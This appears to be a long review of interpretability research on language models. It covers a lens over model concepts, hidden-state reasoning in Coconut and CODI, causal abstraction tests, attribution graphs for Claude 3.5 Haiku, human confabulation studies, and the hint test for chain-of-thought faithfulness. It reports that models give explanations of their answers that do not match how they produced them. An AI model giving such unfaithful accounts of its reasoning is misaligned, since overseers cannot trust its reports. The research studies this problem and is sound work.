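The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, a neuroscientific theory that information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the lens vectors play a similar role, without claiming that the model has experiences. Much of the reviewers' criticism is about this comparison, but some of it also concerns what the lens can recover.

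Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long point out that the model's vocabulary distorts the results. "Dog", "DOG" and the French "chien" may be separate tokens, while "sheepdog" may not have its own. The lens can therefore count one concept several times and miss another. They also question the evidence that the lens vectors form a single system. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the paper, reports that in some parts of the network, about a hundred times as many components read from and write to these vectors as to ordinary ones. But the method selects vectors for their effect on what the model might say, so their wide influence may partly result from how Gurnee and colleagues chose them. Different vectors could also have that influence through unrelated mechanisms.

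The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, think the figure of 25 active concepts may be too high, because several tokens can describe one idea. In later tests with lists of unrelated words, only about six words were present at a time, and one or two in any single layer. Dehaene and Naccache also wrote that the paper hadn't fully demonstrated ignition, the sudden, all-or-nothing entry of information into the workspace. Gurnee and colleagues then added an experiment with ambiguous inputs, in which the activations in later layers switched sharply from one interpretation to the other.

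Nanda expects the lens to miss some concepts and produce false positives, and recommends it for suggesting hypotheses more than for confirming them. Nanda also distinguishes between finding a model's variables, which is mainly what the lens does, and finding the algorithm that computes them.

That distinction limits the kind of justification the lens can provide. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that a list containing "spider", "legs" and "eight" doesn't show how they are related. The reader supplies the statement "a spider has eight legs", just as the reader supplies the connection between "kill" and "humans" in Chalmers's example.

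### Models that reason without writing

Most language models solve hard problems by writing out a chain of thought, which researchers can read, though it may not be faithful. Latent reasoning models work through the problem in hidden states instead, so there are no written steps to read. An ordinary model chooses a token at each step and uses it as the next input, whereas a latent reasoning model feeds the final layer's activation straight back in without choosing a token. This avoids generating many tokens, and an activation can carry more information than a single token.

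Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, tested how much of this hidden reasoning they could recover. They studied two designs, each with six hidden steps:

- **Coconut** starts as a model that writes out its reasoning. Training then replaces the written steps with hidden ones, a stage at a time, until no written steps remain.
- **CODI** learns to reason in writing and in hidden states at the same time, and training pushes the activation at a key token to be similar in both cases. It also passes each activation through a small extra network before feeding it back.

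Dilgren and Wiegreffe built each design on two small language models, GPT-2 Small (124 million weights) and Llama 3.2 (about a billion). They trained the models on arithmetic word problems and, separately, on two sets of logic puzzles about imaginary categories. In one puzzle, Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus, and every wumpus is a zhorpus, so Tom is a zhorpus. The puzzle also includes other statements as distractions.

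### Whether the hidden steps were needed

Before looking for a solution in the hidden steps, Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked whether the models needed them. They stopped the hidden reasoning after zero to five steps and made each model answer.

On the logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer without any hidden steps. Models that wrote out their reasoning needed between 47% and 98% of their steps before their answers settled. In another test, Dilgren and Wiegreffe replaced every hidden step with its average over many problems, which removed anything specific to the current problem. Accuracy on the logic puzzles changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. The hidden steps did matter on arithmetic, where accuracy fell by between 5.8 and 31.5 points.

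This result undermines an earlier explanation of Coconut's success. On the harder set of logic puzzles, the GPT-2 version of Coconut was 98% accurate, compared with 74% for a model that wrote out its reasoning and 76% for one that answered immediately. Coconut's developers had suggested that its hidden states explored several chains of categories at once. They reported that one category usually dominated from the first hidden step, and Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that this category was the model's final answer.

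The advantage seems to have come from training, because Coconut had learned from worked solutions and the model that answered immediately hadn't. When Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained each model to answer in all three ways, Coconut's accuracy on the logic puzzles was the same with hidden steps as without. They also noticed a shortcut in the easier puzzles. At each choice between categories, more statements are about the category that leads to the answer, so a model could succeed by counting mentions without following the logic.

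Someone who recovered a neat chain from the hidden steps of a logic puzzle could have presented it as the model's reasoning, even though the model would have given the same answer without those steps. Dilgren and Wiegreffe looked for solutions in the hidden steps only for the arithmetic problems.

### Searching for a known solution

In one problem, Carmen takes 10 minutes to finish a crossword and 5 minutes to finish a sudoku, and solves 3 crosswords and 8 sudokus. The question is how long this took altogether. The reference solution is:

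10 × 3 = 30

5 × 8 = 40

30 + 40 = 70

Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied vocabulary projection to seven final-layer activations from the GPT-2 version of Coconut. The model feeds the first six back in as input. The table leaves out formatting marks and irrelevant tokens.

| Readout | Numbers at or near the top | Part of the solution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 10 | Inputs to the first step |
| 2 | 30 | Result of the first step |
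| 3 | None | |
| 4 | 5, 8 | Inputs to the second step |
| 5 | 40 | Result of the second step |
| 6 | 30 | Input to the third step |
| 7 | 70 | Answer |

The model answered 70. The whole solution appears here in order, except for the multiplication and addition signs. These rarely appeared in any of the models' readouts, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe didn't search for them. They recovered a sequence of numbers and took the operations from the known solution.

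The automated search works backwards from the answer. It looks for the inputs to the last step among the top ten tokens of the earlier readouts. If one of those inputs is the result of another step, the search looks for that step's inputs in even earlier readouts. A solution counts as found only if every step is present.

For the GPT-2 version of Coconut, the search found the reference solution in 54% of the problems the model answered correctly. This rose to 65% when other valid solutions were allowed, and to 93% when the search could also take inputs from the question without requiring them to appear in the readouts. Both CODI models and the Llama version of Coconut mostly represented results, not inputs. The search found a solution in 65–71% of their correct answers if it could take inputs from the question, but only 8–17% if it couldn't.

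The 93% figure is easier to reach than it sounds, because a two-step problem leaves only one intermediate result to find if the question supplies the other numbers and the answer is already known. Among the problems that the GPT-2 version of Coconut answered correctly, the search succeeded on 99% of those with two steps but only 38% of those with five.

For comparison, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for solutions to five other problems with the same number of steps. They found at least one of these only 2–8% of the time, so the readouts don't contain so many numbers that any solution would fit. But a solution to another problem is easy to rule out because it usually has different inputs and a different answer. Incorrect solutions built from the numbers in the same question would have been a harder test.

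Some failures came from the search rather than the model. In a problem about three people's crabs, the reference solution adds 36 and 40 to get 76, then adds 46 to get 122. The readouts contained 36, 46 and 122, but not 76. The model had apparently added all three numbers at once, which is valid but wasn't on the list of solutions.

The models also represented a correct solution in 24–36% of the problems they got wrong. In one of these, Bailey receives a $5 allowance each week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, and the question is how much Bailey had at the start. The correct steps are 5 × 8 = 40 and 100 − 40 = 60. The model's readouts included 40 and 100, and 60 was among its top ten candidates for the answer, but 140 ranked higher, apparently because the model added the allowance instead of subtracting it. The correct solution could be recovered even though the model didn't base its answer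 on it.

### Recovering a solution nobody has supplied

Searching for a known solution is no use when nobody knows the solution or when the model has made a mistake. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore developed a second method:

1. Take the highest-ranked whole number in each readout as the result of a step. List the calculations that could produce it from numbers in the question, earlier results or an earlier readout.
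2. Test a candidate calculation by changing one of the numbers in the question and rerunning the model. The result in the readout should change as the calculation predicts. Do this three times.
3. Start from the model's answer and work backwards, linking each step to the steps that supplied its inputs.

In one word problem, Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals awarded, and the task is to find the total number awarded. One readout from the Llama version of CODI had 17 as its top number, which could have come from 22 − 5 or, less sensibly, from 5 + 22 − 10.

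| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | New readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The subtraction fits all three changes, while the other calculation fits only the first. Dilgren and Wiegreffe used a change from 22 to 21 as the third test for the subtraction, which it also passed. The method then recovered 22 + 17 = 39 and 39 × 10 = 390, giving a correct solution.

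They ran this method on 460 problems whose numbers were all different and each a single token. When each step had to pass one of three tests, the method recovered a complete solution for 93% of the correct answers from the GPT-2 version of Coconut. This fell to 84% when each step had to pass two tests and 67% when it had to pass all three. The loosest standard is weak, since even 5 + 22 − 10 would pass it. The strictest can reject a correct step if the model makes an arithmetic error on a changed question.

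The method recovered solutions far less often when the model's answer was wrong, with a gap of up to 62 percentage points for the same model. When the method fails to recover a solution, that could therefore be a useful warning that the answer is unreliable.

The Llama version of Coconut had up to 49 percentage points fewer verified solutions than the GPT-2 version. The two versions of CODI differed by no more than 8 points, so the larger language model wasn't a problem in itself. The Llama version of Coconut was also the one that lost only 5.8 points of accuracy when average values replaced its hidden steps. It seems to have relied on those steps less, so they would contain less of its reasoning to recover.

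Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that neither method proves that the model used the recovered solution. Changing the question shows that 17 depends on 22 and 5 in the right way, but not that the model used this 17 to calculate 39, because the changed question could have affected both numbers separately. Testing that would require changing the 17 while leaving the question alone. They cite Cywiński and colleagues (2025), who intervened on hidden states in the Llama version of CODI and found that the model needed the intermediate results. In three-step problems, it stored the first two results in its third and fifth hidden steps.

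### Whether training on written solutions explains the success

Coconut and CODI both learned from written solutions, and Coconut's hidden steps replaced written ones during training. The models' hidden steps could plausibly still resemble written steps such as "10 × 3 = 30". Dilgren and Wiegreffe acknowledge that this training may explain their success and that vocabulary projection may fail on models with weaker ties to written language.

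The Claude results suggest that readable steps don't require this kind of training. Claude is an ordinary text-writing model, yet 21, 42 and 49 appeared in order in its activations. However, its training text presumably included plenty of worked arithmetic, and it still had to produce its answers in words.

A better test would use models that learned to reason in hidden states without copying written steps. One such model, from Geiping and colleagues (2025), runs the same layers repeatedly before it produces a token. According to Dilgren and Wiegreffe, Lu and colleagues (2025) applied versions of vocabulary projection to it and found evidence against structured, step-by-step reasoning. The readouts also became less meaningful with more repetitions. These results fit the idea that written solutions made Coconut and CODI easy to read. But the model's design is also very different from theirs,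 and it might represent its steps in a form that vocabulary projection can't read.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe report that Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer version of Coconut from scratch on the logic puzzles, and that its hidden states favoured all the categories it could reach after a given number of steps. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues (2026) confirmed that models trained from scratch search many paths at once, while those adapted from an existing language model don't. Researchers looking for the correct chain in a model trained from scratch could find it, because each category in the chain would be present at the right step. But the categories on the dead ends would be present too, so an account that listed only the correct chain would leave out most of the model's search.

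## Testing an account by changing the state it refers to

If an activation in a network holds the sum of two numbers, overwriting it with a different sum should change the network's answer by a predictable amount. The swaps of "spider" for "ant" with the Jacobian lens each tested one prediction of this kind. A justification usually has several steps, and testing it this way requires a prediction for each.

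### Swapping a partial sum

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain how to test a whole algorithm, using the example of a network that adds three whole numbers from 0 to 9. A person might add the first two and then the third:

S = x + y

output = S + z

To find out whether the network does the same, a researcher would:

1. Choose a place in the network, L, that might hold S.
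2. Pick two inputs, a base and a source. Work out what the algorithm would output for the base if S had its value from the source.
3. Run the network on the source and copy the activation at L.
4. Run the network on the base, but paste in the copied activation at L.
5. Compare the network's output with the algorithm's.

Steps 3 and 4 are an interchange intervention. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, S becomes 4 + 5 = 9, so the network should output 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. If the network's output matches the algorithm's for every pair of inputs, and the same is true for the algorithm's other variables, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means each variable corresponds to some part of the network, and changing the variable has the same effect as changing that part.

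Real networks rarely pass every test, so researchers use a graded score called interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as follows:

accuracy = number of swaps where the algorithm and the network give the same output ÷ number of swaps tried

Suppose the network actually adds y and z first, so that L holds y + z. The account above is then wrong, but it still passes the test with (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), because 1 + (5 + 6) is also 12. Other pairs reveal the mistake:

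| Base | Source | Prediction if L holds x + y | Output if L holds y + z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 7, 0, 3 | 10 | 4 |
| 2, 2, 2 | 5, 1, 8 | 8 | 11 |

The accuracy here is 1 in 4. It would be 6.7% over all one million pairs of inputs, since the two columns agree only when x and z change by the same amount. Measuring fidelity would not reveal the mistake, because both algorithms always give the right total.

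The test also distinguishes between the two small networks in the first section. Suppose someone believes that the first network's first hidden unit detects "the first input without the second", as the other network's does. They take that unit's value for the input (0, 1) and paste it into a run on (0, 0). Such a detector would be off for both inputs, so the output should stay at 0. But the unit's value is 1 for (0, 1), and the output changes to 1.

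Unlike a probe, an interchange intervention gives no credit to information that the network never uses, because swapping it has no effect.

Geiger and colleagues then tried the method on a language task, deciding whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, for pairs such as "every baker eats no bread" and "no angry baker eats no bread". A transformer got 88% right and an older type of network got 46%. The candidate algorithm worked out how matching phrases in the two sentences relate and then combined the results. Interchange interventions showed that the transformer partly followed this algorithm, but gave no evidence that the older network did.

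A variable can be spread across units that also store other variables. Suppose the adding network stores two numbers, x + y + z and x + y − z. It would store (6, 0) for the base (1, 2, 3) and (15, 3) for the source (4, 5, 6). Half the sum of the two stored numbers is x + y, and half their difference is z. To replace the base's x + y with the source's while keeping the base's z, a researcher converts to these new coordinates, makes the swap and converts back, which gives (9 + 3, 9 − 3) = (12, 6). Distributed alignment search, the method of *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), learns suitable coordinates through training.

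### Building an attribution graph

Interchange interventions need an algorithm to test, and researchers have no systematic way of coming up with one. For a chatbot's answer to an arbitrary question, they may not know where to start. An attribution graph provides a hypothesis drawn from the network itself, for one prompt at a time. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, build one in seven steps:

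1. **Train a substitute.** Because many of a transformer's units have several meanings, the researchers train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the output of each layer's block of units using its own units, called features. Training penalises it for having many features active at once, and many of the resulting features have a meaning that people can recognise.
2. **Install it.** Putting the transcoder in place of the original blocks produces the replacement model.
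3. **Fit it to one prompt.** The researchers copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine where each token takes information from. They also add error terms to make up the difference between the transcoder's outputs and those of the original blocks. On this prompt, the replacement model now gives exactly the original output.
4. **Draw the graph.** The nodes are the prompt's tokens, the active features, the error terms and the likely outputs. The strength of an arrow from one feature to another is the first feature's activity multiplied by the weight that connects them.
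5. **Prune it.** A program removes the nodes and arrows that contribute little to the output.
6. **Label it.** People read examples of text that activate each feature, give it a name, and group features that play similar roles.
7. **Test it.** The researchers change groups of features in the original model and check whether the effects match the graph.

Before step 3, the replacement model only roughly matches the original. For a small research model with 18 layers, the largest transcoder had 10 million features, and the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test used only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the largest transcoder had 30 million features, of which about 235 were active at each token.

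The program prunes the nodes with the least influence on the output. It calculates a node's influence along each path to the output, then adds these values together. If "say Austin" gets 60% of its input from "Texas", and "Texas" gets 80% of its input from "Dallas", then the influence of "Dallas" on "say Austin" along this path is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48. Pruning typically removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. Heavier pruning makes a graph easier to read but less complete. For one prompt about an acronym, cutting the graph from 236 nodes to 27 lowered its completeness score from 0.87 to 0.58.

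### Dallas, Texas, Austin

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of the prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". The model could have produced this answer in two steps, first identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital, or from a memorised link between Dallas and Austin.

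In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, and "capital" features activate "say a capital" features, which make the model more likely to name a capital. Both paths lead to "say Austin" features. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed groups of features in the original model. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but hardly affected "say a capital", and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made the model complete the sentence with words that weren't capitals.

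They also built a graph for the same prompt with Oakland instead of Dallas, which gave them a group of "California" features. When they suppressed the "Texas" features in the Dallas prompt and activated the "California" ones, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model represents the state in an intermediate step, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas and nothing in it pointed to California.

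The graph also has arrows directly from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model seems to have used the memorised link as well as the two-step route. "Dallas is in Texas, and the capital of Texas is Austin" is therefore a sound justification and a correct but incomplete process explanation.

### Adding 36 and 59

Ameisen and colleagues gave the same model the problem 36 + 59. The graph has two main paths. One uses the rough sizes of the numbers to estimate a total near 92. The other uses only the last digits, and contains a feature that responds when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9. This feature activates another feature for totals ending in 5. Together, "near 92" and "ends in 5" give 95.

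The feature for 6 and 9 works like an entry in a memorised addition table, and there is a mathematical reason for having such a step. A feature is active when a weighted sum of its inputs is high enough. Write f(a, b) for that sum, measured from the threshold, when the numbers are a and b. Each number contributes separately, so

f(1, 4) + f(2, 3) = f(1, 3) + f(2, 4)

If a feature is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, both terms on the left are positive, so at least one on the right must be positive too. The feature is then also active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, so it can't be a detector for totals of 5. The network has to combine the inputs in an intermediate step.

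Interventions on the original model mostly agreed with the graph. Suppressing the feature for a last digit of 6 disrupted the last-digit path but left the estimate mostly intact, and the model answered 98. This makes some sense, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the feature for 9 should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. Ameisen and colleagues warn against reading too much into these particular numbers.

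The addition feature was also active outside arithmetic, in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model had to supply the year. Volume 36 came out in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998, as the same account of the feature predicted.

Lindsey and colleagues also asked the model how it had got 95. It answered that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. Their graph for this conversation showed the same features as before. The school method justifies 95, but it doesn't match the process they found. In the school method, the tens digit depends on what the last digits carry over, whereas the model still estimated the total when the last-digit path was disrupted. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain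 addition by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to add through a separate process that gave it no access to its own method.

Addition is also a rare case where researchers can check a feature's label completely, by running all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100. Ameisen and colleagues found that they had made numerous mistakes when labelling these features from text examples alone. For instance, they had mislabelled a feature for "6 plus 9" as one for "the total ends in 5". They expect such mistakes to be worse for vaguer subjects, such as the many features involved in refusing a request.

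### How demanding the tests are

If an attribution graph has a direct arrow from one feature to another, suppressing the first will nearly always weaken the second, because the experiment holds the attention patterns fixed and uses the same weights as the graph. Effects further along test the graph better. In the Dallas case, the weakening of "Texas" is little evidence for the graph, and the change to "Sacramento" is stronger evidence. Lindsey and colleagues also treat effects on the model's output as the most important check.

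The size of the change matters too. Ameisen and colleagues often had to push features to negative multiples of their normal values, or add new ones at well above their usual strength, before the output changed. They also tried different ranges of layers and usually reported the range with the largest effect. They think strong pushes are necessary because the features capture only part of each mechanism. An interchange intervention, by contrast, uses a value the network produced on a real input, so its result is better evidence of what the state normally does.

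More systematic tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues suppressed every feature in turn across 20 prompts, and the effects on later features had a correlation of 0.72 with the graph's predictions. But when they made the same change in the replacement model and in the original, the two models' responses were similar one layer later and diverged over the following layers. A graph that is right about nearby steps may therefore be wrong about the end of a long chain.

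### Failures and labour

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published cases come from that quarter and cover only a small part of what the model did.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* lists the kinds of prompt that tend to fail. Some are too long, since the method hadn't been scaled beyond about a hundred tokens. Others require a long chain of internal steps, and the method loses information at each one. Unusual wording is a problem because the transcoder may have no features for it. When a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes for the scrambled words were error terms, so nobody could trace why the model refused. Each graph also covers only one output token, so it helps little when the reasoning is spread over several paragraphs.

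The fixed attention patterns cause another kind of failure. Ameisen and colleagues asked the model when the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The graph shows that the model answered B because it attended to option B, but not why it attended there, which is the main thing to explain. Similarly, when the model repeats an earlier word, the graph just has an arrow from that word to the output.

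Graphs normally include only active features, so they are also bad at explaining why a model didn't do something. MYCIN could explain why it hadn't done something because its history tree recorded rejected rules. Lindsey and colleagues found an explanation in one case by comparing two prompts. The model named Michael Jordan's sport, but declined to name one for Michael Batkin, an invented person. Features for declining seem to be active by default, and features for familiar people seem to switch them off. When the researchers boosted the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt, the model named a sport, such as chess. But when they boosted the "unknown name" features in the Jordan prompt, the model didn't decline, although the graph implied that it would. They report that failed predictions like this were uncommon in their case studies.

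Understanding one graph can take a researcher over an hour, and Anthropic's announcement of the work estimated a few hours, even for prompts of only tens of words. In May 2025, Anthropic released free tools for making graphs of openly available models, so more people can make them, but they still have to interpret the graphs themselves. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) tries to automate some of this interpretation. A language model picks out the main concepts in a prompt, then writes four or five variants with the same sentence structure but different content, such as other cities in place of Dallas. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also proposes having language models do the labelling.

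### When several accounts pass

Passing a test is good evidence for an account only if rival accounts would have failed it. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that they could test every candidate explanation and see whether the rivals failed. One network had two hidden layers of three units and learned to tell whether exactly one of two inputs is on.

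Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways. Starting from the network, they found many parts that could each do the whole task alone, and each part had several valid interpretations as a set of logical steps. Starting from candidate algorithms, they tested only two and found that both had an interchange accuracy of 100%. Each algorithm also fitted in several places in the network. They conclude that these explanations aren't identifiable, by analogy with statistics, where a quantity is identifiable if the data allow only one value for it.

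The first small network from earlier shows how this can happen. Take two accounts of its hidden layer:

- The hidden layer holds the number of inputs that are on, and the output unit checks whether that number is 1.
- The hidden layer holds the answer, and the output unit passes it on.

With four inputs, there are 16 ways to choose a base and a source. Swapping the whole hidden activation always produces the source's answer, as both accounts predict, so both score 16 out of 16. The second account is still misleading, because the output unit does part of the computation by subtracting twice the second hidden unit from the first. A researcher would have to change the two hidden units separately to discover this.

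Méloux and colleagues compared explanations that had the same purpose and the same kind of simplification, so that any difference was a real conflict, because accounts at different levels of detail can all be true. For example, Barez and colleagues note that researchers in the 1990s described recurrent networks as machines that move between a few states, whereas others would now map the connections between components. A network could fit both descriptions.

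It is unclear how far the result extends to large models. A network with two inputs allows very few tests, while a language model allows vastly more, which should rule out many rival accounts. But a language model also has far more places where an algorithm could be implemented, and nobody can check them all.

Méloux and colleagues discuss several replies. One is to stop expecting a unique explanation and accept any account that predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it. This is reasonable for an engineer who wants to correct a fault, since two accounts that lead to the same successful repair are equally useful. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to know why the network gave a particular answer, because the reasons may differ between accounts. Other replies are to adopt stricter criteria or to require an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

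In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) found a more general problem with causal abstraction, which needs a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. In the adding network, the mapping simply took half the total of two numbers, but the definition allows mappings of any complexity. Sutter and colleagues prove that, as a result, any network can be mapped perfectly to any algorithm, given some assumptions they consider reasonable.

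Two of these assumptions are that different inputs always produce different hidden activations, and that the hidden activations can produce every possible output. The mapping can then act roughly as a huge lookup table. It identifies the input from the activation, looks up the values that the algorithm's variables would have, and, after a swap, finds an activation that makes the network give the predicted output. The mapping therefore performs all the computation that the account attributes to the network.

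The first small network doesn't meet the first assumption, since its hidden activation is (1, 0) whether the input is (1, 0) or (0, 1). No mapping from that layer, however complicated, could recover which of the two inputs was on, so the other network's account would still fail.

Sutter and colleagues also showed the problem in practice by testing untrained language models with random weights on the "Mary and John" task from the study of GPT-2 small. With a flexible enough mapping, an algorithm for the task reached an interchange accuracy of 100%, even though the models couldn't do the task.

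The problem disappears if the mapping must be linear, meaning that it only multiplies the numbers by fixed weights and adds them up. Most published work imposes this restriction. But there is good evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly, and a linear mapping would miss those. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because there is no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow.

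In their experiments, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect score as training progressed, so the complexity of the mapping seems to partly reflect what the network has learned. A high score for a trained network is also more convincing if the same kind of mapping scores much lower on an untrained one. But this doesn't answer Méloux and colleagues, whose rival accounts passed without any elaborate mapping.

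### Features that belong to the substitute

Another objection to attribution graphs is that they describe the replacement model, not the original. Šekrst and Geld compare the replacement model to a laboratory animal that biologists study in place of the organism that interests them. Conclusions about the original model depend on the two models being similar inside, and matching outputs can't establish that.

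Rudin made a similar complaint about surrogates, but a transcoder has to meet a stricter standard than those surrogates because it is trained to match the original model at every layer, not only in the final output. Ameisen and colleagues accept that this doesn't guarantee the same mechanism. A transcoder that matched the original model perfectly on its training data could still work differently and go wrong on unfamiliar inputs.

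They also give an example where the substitute may have the wrong structure. The model completes the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:" with "Denmark". A simpler transcoder, in which each feature contributes to only one layer, gave a path through seven Copenhagen features in a row. The cross-layer transcoder merged these into features in the first layer, which made the graph much easier to read. But in the simpler version, Copenhagen and Denmark features also reinforced one another from layer to layer. If the original model does this too, the more readable graph omits it.

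The usual reply is that the tests use the original model. Šekrst and Geld agree that this helps, since the original model produced the answer "Sacramento", and a badly wrong substitute would tend to predict effects that don't occur. But they think this only reduces the problem, because the researchers still changed features that came from the transcoder. The "Sacramento" result shows that adding a certain pattern of numbers makes the model treat the state as California. The result would look much the same whether the original model had one internal state for "Texas" or several that the transcoder had merged.

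## Rationalisation in people and in models' written reasoning

Asking a language model for its reasons is faster than tracing its features, but the reply may be a rationalisation, as it was for the sum 36 + 59. A rationalisation supports an output without describing how that output was produced. It needn't be a lie, since the speaker can believe it, and every step of its argument can be correct.

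Anyone who knows arithmetic can give a good argument for 95, whatever method they used, so readers can't tell from an explanation's fluency whether it is a rationalisation. They need separate evidence about the process that produced the answer. Psychologists began collecting such evidence long before language models existed.

### People explaining their choices

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by looked at a row of four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. They chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it, virtually everyone denied that it had mattered.

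In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean–moon" and were later asked to name, for example, a detergent. Memorising the pairs raised the frequency of related answers such as "Tide" from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students remembered the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known detergent or that their mother used it.

Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly have caused their behaviour. In a third study that supports this, students read an extract from a novel, with or without a description of a baby's messy crib. The description made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who hadn't read it predicted much the same effect, so the readers' reports contained little that an outsider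 couldn't have guessed. On Nisbett and Wilson's theory, people are sometimes right about their reasons because the plausible cause happens to be the real one.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they chose situations where they expected people to be wrong. Smith and Miller objected in 1978 that the studies compared individual reports with effects measured across groups, a point Šekrst and Geld mention. Some people would have picked the right-most stockings anyway, and the data don't show which people these were. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptical interpretations of the stocking study are mistaken about what people should be able to introspect on.

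In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome in a simple decision task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues avoided the problem with groups by recording each person's choice. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and sometimes asked for the reasons. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected face instead. People noticed the swap at the time in only 46 of 354 of these trials (13%), and in no more than 26% counting later reports of noticing.

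Many people therefore explained a choice they hadn't made. Some of their reasons fit only the face in front of them, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman. Others fit only the original choice, such as a smile when the woman in the photograph in front of them looked solemn. Raters scored the explanations for emotion, detail and certainty without knowing which followed a swap, and found no difference between those that did and those that didn't. This is strong evidence that people can't identify a rationalisation by its fluency. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from behaviour and pupil measurements that people covertly detect swaps, so they may notice more than they mention.

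Rebouillat, Leonetti and Kouider (2021), in *People confabulate with high confidence*, tested how much people retain of their original choice after false feedback about it. Thirty people watched a face and a spiral superimposed on a screen and chose which to attend to, while a computer inferred their choice from electrodes on the scalp. The computer then displayed the inferred choice in 75% of trials (true feedback) and the other image in the rest (false feedback). People's reports matched the inferred choice 71% of the time after true feedback and 57% after false feedback. After false feedback, their confident reports were less accurate (46%) than their unconfident ones (66%). Confident errors tended to follow weak and noisy brain signals.

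The computer was only about 78% accurate in training, so it probably made some of these apparent errors itself. Even so, the results suggest that people combine internal evidence with outside cues and rely more on the cues when the internal evidence is poor.

### Reporting what one attended to

Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argue that people can reliably report the information they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. But explaining why they did something often requires information that was never in short-term memory. The students in the word-pair study had never compared themselves with students who hadn't memorised the pairs, so they couldn't remember being more likely to say "Tide" and could only infer an explanation.

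Both pairs of psychologists discuss a 1931 experiment by Norman Maier, in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When people got stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questions. One participant, a psychology professor, said the idea came from an image of monkeys swinging from trees. But Ericsson and Simon point out that everyone who described reaching the solution in more than one step did mention the hint. Those who got the idea all at once may have had no steps to remember.

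Reports made during a task are much more accurate. In a card-sorting study that Ericsson and Simon cite, people said where they would put each card and then put it there on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. Ericsson and Simon also argue that an incomplete report can still be right about what it includes.

### Written steps and the hint test

A language model writes its chain of thought before the answer, so the chain resembles thinking aloud more than an explanation given afterwards. It differs from a symbolic reasoning trace, though the two look alike, because the answer need not depend on the written steps. MYCIN could use Rule 090 to conclude that an organism required therapy only if the rule's conditions had been met. A language model chooses each token using all the text so far, including the question, so it can get the answer directly from the question without using the steps in between.

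Turpin and colleagues (2023) found a way to catch some of the resulting omissions, now known as the hint test. A typical version works like this:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint towards a different answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is B".
3. Keep the cases where the model switches to the hinted answer.
4. Count how often its written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

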